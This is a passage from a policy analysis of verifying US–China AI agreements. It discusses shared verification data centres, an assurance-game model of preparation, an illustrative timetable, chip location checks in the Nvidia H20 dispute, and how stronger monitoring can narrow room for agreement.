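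### A target for spies

A building that held two rivals' secrets would attract capable intelligence services. Checking only a sample of snapshots doesn't protect the Prover much, because each one contains the whole model at that point in the training run. A thief who copied a snapshot from the last day would have a model almost as good as the finished one.

Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no civilian AI data centre was believed to be secure against a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces. They propose combining several precautions. The site would hold the material only while it is needed and have few or no outside connections, and two parties who distrust each other would watch it constantly. This monitoring might even make the site more secure than an ordinary data centre.

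That argument is reasonable for commercial models, which companies already run in buildings with weaker protection. It is much less convincing for military models, because a military that has kept a model on an isolated base would take on a large new risk by sending it to another country. A first agreement could exclude military models, but it would then give no assurance about some of the systems that rivals fear most.

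### Who gains power

The facility could also give too much power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They recommend limiting verification to very large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Harack and colleagues reply that their scheme leaves the Prover in control of its own chips and data. The shared site can report a breach but can't switch anything off. They also think hosting the site would give a country little diplomatic or military power, especially if there were several sites.

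This reply is persuasive for a facility that only answers agreed questions. It is weaker for the two-key lock and for large neutral data centres, which let one state withhold another's model or put its computing at risk. Governments may want these features because they give states more to lose by cheating or leaving, but they should treat such features as enforcement and negotiate them separately. Countries outside the agreement may also object if a few powers use the site to set rules for everyone's AI. Making some of these countries hosts or sources of neutral experts would give them a role, though not necessarily a vote on the rules.

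### What nobody has built

Nobody seems to have built a shared verification data centre, even as a small pilot between rival states. There also seems to be no published case of rivals jointly manufacturing chips for AI verification or jointly guarding a trusted cluster. The demonstration by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which Harack describes, didn't test joint guards, a hostile host or an attack by a state.

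Work published in 2026 fills in some details but leaves these gaps open. The network device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* exists as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. Its designers point to existing equipment that does similar jobs at full speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The design assumes that inspectors have already closed every other route out of the building, and it leaves re-running the cluster's work to others.

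Harack and colleagues think states could plausibly start building a shared site at once. They see the main technical obstacle as a set of security problems with no publicly known robust solutions, and they call developing the site, or discovering that it is infeasible, "a major crux for the future of AI verification". A small site that handled only public models could show whether two states can guard, inspect and repair it together in practice. To find out whether it could also keep secrets, the states would have to plant some there and let their best attackers try to steal them.

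## Keeping unilateral and joint work in step

A shared site requires two states to take part, as does most of the equipment that would supply it with material to check. Each government has to decide how much to spend on its own preparations before it knows whether the other will do the same. If both wait, neither will be ready when a chance of agreement comes, but if they prepare separately, their equipment may not work together.

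### Why both sides may wait

Suppose two states would each gain 10 from an AI agreement, and preparing for it costs each of them 1. If both prepare, the chance of reaching the agreement is 40 per cent. Otherwise it is 5 per cent, because they couldn't check the agreement.

| | B prepares | B doesn't prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A prepares | Each gets 3 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| A doesn't prepare | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | Each gets 0.5 |

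If both states prepare, each can expect 3, which is 40 per cent of 10 minus the cost of 1. If neither prepares, each can expect 0.5, which is 5 per cent of 10. A state that prepares alone pays the cost but still has only the 5 per cent chance.

Preparing to verify an agreement is what game theorists call an assurance game. Each state does better by preparing if it expects the other to prepare, and by saving its money if it expects the other to do nothing. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that states face over keeping an agreement, in which each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Because "both prepare" and "neither prepares" are each stable, two states could stay unprepared for years even though both would rather be ready. Harack and colleagues likewise warn that a failure to develop verification can lock states into outcomes they dislike.

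A can escape the trap without a promise from B. With these figures, preparing is worthwhile for A if it thinks B is at least 29 per cent likely to prepare. A could also prepare first and let B see it. A can predict that B would follow, because B would then get 3 by preparing and only 0.5 by holding back. Secret preparation wouldn't give B this reason to follow, so states have a reason to publish budgets and designs as well as test results.

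Going first won't help if the rival doesn't much want the agreement. Suppose B is well ahead in AI and values the agreement at 2 instead of 10. Joint preparation would then raise B's expected value by only 0.7, less than the cost of 1, so B would stay out and A would have wasted its money. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on lessons from arms control, that a state that expects a lasting advantage from its lead has little reason to accept monitoring.

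The two states can also fail even if both prepare. If A's network taps hash traffic in a way that B's machines can't check, the chance of agreement might rise only to 10 per cent. Each state would then get 1 minus the cost of 1, leaving zero, which is worse than if neither had prepared. Even if A were certain that B would prepare, it would need at least a one-in-six chance that their equipment would be compatible to make its own preparation worthwhile.

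Domestic benefits can make it worthwhile for a state to prepare alone, which is why the sorting test was whether a step is worth taking without an agreement. If preparing also brings each state 1.5 in domestic benefits, such as better protection against model theft, a state that prepares alone gets 1 instead of −0.5. Each state then does better by preparing, whether or not the other does.

But equipment can be useful at home and still be incompatible with the other state's. Each state would get 1.5 from incompatible equipment, which is good reason to carry on, but would miss the 4.5 that compatible equipment would bring. Two governments could spend years on useful domestic research without noticing that neither could use the other's records. Exchanging file formats and some test data early would take them very little effort by comparison.

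No government could fill in this table with real figures. The hardest figure to estimate is how much preparation raises the chance of an agreement. In the example, preparation with no domestic benefits is worth its cost only if it raises that chance by more than ten percentage points. The nuclear precedents are too few and too varied to base an estimate on.

### A timetable for a network tap

The order of the steps also affects how long the work takes. The example below uses invented durations for a programme that develops a network tap and a shared site to go with it.

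| Step | Months needed | Can start after | Earliest dates (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | 3 | Nothing | 0 to 3 |
| Build a prototype | 6 | Requirements | 3 to 9 |
| Publish the design and run a bug bounty | 6 | Prototype | 9 to 15 |
| Vet the design jointly | 6 | Bug bounty | 15 to 21 |
| Build the shared site | 12 | Requirements | 3 to 15 |
| Hold a joint trial | 3 | Vetting and shared site | 21 to 24 |
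| Install the equipment | 12 | Trial | 24 to 36 |

Done one after another, the steps take 48 months. Building the site while engineers work on the tap cuts this to 36.

The overlap works only if a rival joins early enough. The site has six months to spare, so the rival could agree to help build it as late as month 9 without delaying the programme. If the rival joined in month 15, when joint vetting is due to begin, the site wouldn't be finished until month 27 and the whole programme would take 42 months. A government that times its diplomacy to the first device that needs vetting could therefore start talks too late.

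Running the bug bounty during the joint vetting would save another six months, but it is riskier. If a contestant found a serious flaw near the end, both sides would have to vet the repaired design again. Each side's few qualified engineers would also have spent months on faults that outsiders could have found first.

A rejection at the vetting stage causes a much longer delay. The engineers would have to build a new prototype, publish it and submit it for vetting again, which adds 18 months. Suppose the two sides could avoid some rejections by spending two months discussing the requirements before anyone built a prototype. The discussion would save time on average if it cut the risk of rejection by more than 2/18, or about 11 percentage points. If it cut the risk from 40 to 15 per cent, the two-month discussion would avoid an average of four and a half months of delay.

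That calculation leaves out what a state might reveal during the discussion, and it assumes that both the rival's engineers and its security agency take part. The agency should see at least a short description of what the tap reads, what leaves the building and who makes the parts.

The agreement's rules could also go out of date while engineers are building the equipment. Daley calls training computation defensible to monitor in the near term, but not a permanent measure of what a model can do. Developers find ways to get the same abilities from less training computation, and some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question. Suppose, hypothetically, that efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a limit of 10^26 operations would allow a model that would originally have needed 8 × 10^26. The requirements should let the parties change the limit in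 software, without replacing the taps.

### Published estimates of the time required

The invented timetable is easier to judge beside the estimates from Harack and colleagues, some of which appeared earlier.

| Work | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Design, build and deploy off-chip devices | Perhaps as little as several months of focused effort |
| Make a few key data centres verifiable in a crash programme | About one year |
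| Build more robust systems that cover more computing | One to three years of intense effort |
| Add new features to AI chips and get enough of those chips into use | Several years |

These are judgements about work that nobody has done at scale. They are compatible with the 36-month example, but they rest on different assumptions about what is ready. Several months might be enough to design and build a device, as in the example, where the prototype is finished by month 9. Most of the remaining time in the example goes to outside scrutiny, vetting and installation, and a rival could slow down much of that work.

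A one-year crash programme couldn't spend a year on installation after the other preparations, so it would have to cover few buildings and use existing technology, such as confidential computing. The states would get a system sooner, but it would be less secure, so this approach would suit commercial models better than military ones.

New chip features take longest because a manufacturer has to design the feature and then sell enough chips that have it. Suppose the design takes two years and the world's stock of AI chips then grows by half each year, with no old chips retired (again, invented figures). Chips with the feature would make up a third of the stock three years after design began and 56 per cent after four. Meanwhile, the states would need another way to check the older chips. A government that wants the feature in a future agreement therefore has to persuade chipmakers to add it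 years before there is a treaty.

A change to chips can also affect relations with a rival long before any agreement, because the rival may already be buying them.

### Chip location and the H20 dispute

In May 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which aimed to stop smugglers from diverting American AI chips to China. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* discusses the method described earlier, timing a chip's replies to a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away. That is too imprecise to identify a building, but it could show that a chip near a server in Malaysia isn't in Shanghai. A slow reply proves less, because a busy network may have delayed it.

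In July, the White House called for officials to explore using such features. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip sold in China. The regulator's statement, quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), cited the American lawmakers' calls for tracking and said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

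Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. It urged American policymakers not to require them, warning that they would "fracture trust in US technology", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025). At the time, the tracking proposals were not yet a rule, and nobody had set technical requirements. Nvidia could not conclusively prove its denial because finished chips are so hard to inspect.

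#### From proposal to practice

The American chip industry opposed the bill too. In March 2026, a trade association that includes Nvidia said the requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported his account and added that Nvidia had put nothing in writing and hadn't responded to requests for comment.

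Pressure grew in November, when a criminal investigation into Megaspeed became a political scandal. Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, is suspected of smuggling chips to China but says it follows export law. At the end of the month, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for checking which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, and the US Commerce Department would use the results in audits.

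The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. By 11 November, the Senate had put the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, though The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) noted that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Act in the final version. Congress still had to pass the package.

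The bill is less intrusive than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. Infobae reports that companies could comply through inspections or sworn declarations instead of signals from the chips, and that the system could locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before connecting. That would be much closer to the remote shutdown that worried the Chinese regulator.

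#### Did the proposals damage trust?

The regulator's statement is direct evidence that they contributed to suspicion before they had any legal force. But China had other reasons to question Nvidia. Washington had restricted sales of the H20 in April and then promised in July to let them resume, which showed Chinese companies how easily they could lose their supply. Chinese officials may also have wanted those companies to buy domestic chips.

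In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China, but Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The delay doesn't show whether Beijing feared backdoors or wanted to help its own chipmakers, because either could explain it. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed chips.

The American restrictions of November 2026 required new licences for advanced chips in five countries and limited Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, a foreign ministry spokesman called them economic coercion and said they went against understandings between the two governments. He objected to Chinese companies losing access to chips, whereas the regulator's complaint in 2025 was about what the chips might do. Publishing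 the code of a tracking tool might help with the regulator's complaint but would not address the spokesman's.

The proposals didn't stop the US and China from agreeing in 2026 to hold an AI dialogue, so they don't seem to have caused a general loss of trust. But they do seem to have made China less likely to rely on a location check if an American company runs it, the US government receives the results, and it was introduced to keep chips out of China. This is only one case, though, and nobody can say how China would have treated Nvidia if Congress had never proposed tracking.

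The Commerce Department could reduce the damage when it writes the rules. It could require chips to report only which country they are in, publish the procedure, and let foreign engineers test whether the tool collects anything else. Harack and colleagues say that less precise location methods can help protect militaries, which may not want to reveal where their chips are. They also suggest recording a "logical" location, where a state publicly takes responsibility for a chip and agrees to ways of checking its claims, including short-notice inspections. A rival could then hold that state to account without always knowing where the chip is.

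Keeping location checks separate from any power to disable chips would also help. American officials could ask whether they would allow a given feature in Chinese chips installed in American data centres. If they wouldn't, they should expect China to object and shouldn't plan to use the feature in a mutual agreement. It may still be worth having for export controls, but the government should weigh the lost trust against its benefits.

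### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

The H20 dispute involved a fear of what chips might secretly do, but Daley's essay raises a problem that could arise even if every device did exactly what its makers claimed. He considers an agreement in which the United States and China would each declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor them. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without limiting the runs.

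To check a declaration, a Verifier might want records of chips, power use and network traffic. Better analysis software would find more violations in those records, but it would also reveal more about things the agreement doesn't cover, such as how quickly the Prover could gather computing power in a crisis. Future software may extract even more from stored records, so the Prover shares less, which leaves the Verifier less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the Verifier's country can cite this uncertainty to demand more access, which worries the Prover further.

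Suppose, for example, that a Verifier needs at least 4 units of data and a Prover will share at most 6. Any amount from 4 to 6 would suit both.

| What changes | Least the Verifier accepts | Most the Prover shares | Room for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 6 | 4 to 6 |
| Better software, and the Prover is slightly more cautious | 2 | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Better software, and the Prover fears what it may reveal later | 3 | 2 | None |
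| The same fear, and domestic opponents demand more access | 5 | 2 | None, with a wider gap |

Better software helps in the second row and does harm in the third, because the result depends on which side's limit moves further. Daley says only that a stronger monitor can leave less room for agreement, and he doesn't claim to have measured how often this happens.

There is good evidence that monitoring data can reveal more than its owner intended. An Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 advanced Nvidia chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, although American rules bar their export to China. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* explains that Lava identified them through an Nvidia tool that data centre operators install to monitor their servers' health. The tool is meant for internal use, but outsiders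 can often reach it, sometimes without a password. Lava still couldn't tell where the chips were. The exposure was a lapse in ordinary security that a password might have prevented, so it is weak evidence about a carefully designed verification system.

Nuclear history gives some evidence against the rest of the argument. Better measurement seems to have reduced American demands for inspections before 1963 and American accusations after 1988. But the nuclear cases may be too encouraging, because they involved measuring one kind of physical event, while records from an AI data centre could reveal something about many kinds of work at once.

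Only information that the other side would not learn otherwise should count against an agreement. Intelligence agencies will use better software on satellite images whatever happens in the negotiations. If the images already show a data centre's size, declaring that size gives away nothing more, so better spying makes the declaration easier to accept.

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*, which means that a monitoring system should separate the proof of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the system collected, kept and passed on. The shared verification data centre is meant to work this way, and if it did, better software would have little to analyse. Daley writes that recent research has measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he thinks it is unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state. The system also could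 not control what a state learns from other sources.

The early parts of Daley's argument are well supported, and the full cycle is a plausible risk that no AI agreement has yet tested. The risk is serious enough to affect the order of work, because if one state improves its analysis software alone, its rival may withdraw data it had been willing to share. Each project to improve detection should therefore be paired with a team that tries to extract secrets from the same data. The two sides should repeat that test after every major upgrade and agree on a date for deleting old records.

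They should also settle how good the checks must be before the political argument begins. For instance, they could require a 90 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of more than half the permitted size before it finishes. A politician could still argue that 90 per cent is too low, but would have to defend that as a judgement about risk. Daley suggests agreeing beforehand on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclosing who funds the tests and having independent teams repeat them. Critics would then need to show a test result before asking for more access. He expects these measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

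Speed causes a similar conflict. Harack and colleagues note that a Prover may prefer to delay handing over data, because this can reduce the security risk, while a Verifier wants to know about violations quickly. In Daley's example, the Verifier needs speed because finding a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model gives no warning. For the 87-day run described earlier, a check every four weeks would give the Verifier three chances to raise an alarm before the end, and a yearly check might give none. As a compromise, the Prover could report the total computation used while the run is under way, and the Verifier could leave detailed checks of the model until afterwards.

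### Failures to watch for

Some of these problems are visible long before they stop the work. The table lists signs a planner could look for and what to do about each.

| Failure | Early sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Each state waits for the other | Both governments promise money only once talks have progressed | Start with work that is useful at home, and publish the budget and results |
| The equipment is incompatible | Neither side's software can read the other's test records | Exchange formats and sample data before finishing the prototypes |
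| The rival rejects the design | Its security agency hasn't commented on the requirements | Pause for a short consultation before building |
| A state commits to a design too early | It orders mass production before joint vetting | Pay only for prototypes until both sides accept the design |
| The shared site delays everything | The device is nearly ready for vetting and the site has no host | Begin looking for a host as soon as the requirements are written |
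| Export controls discredit verification | A rival's regulator cites them when questioning equipment | Separate location checks from shutdown powers, and let outsiders test the tools |
| Monitoring exposes secrets | A test team learns facts that the Prover didn't declare | Collect less, delete it sooner and repeat the test after each upgrade |
| The required standard keeps rising | Critics demand more access without new test results | Agree on the size, probability and speed of detection before the trial |
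| Checks come too late | Results arrive after the developer has put the model into use | Report rough totals during training and check the details later |
| The rule goes out of date | Models below the limit gain abilities it was meant to catch | Set regular reviews and make the limit adjustable in software |
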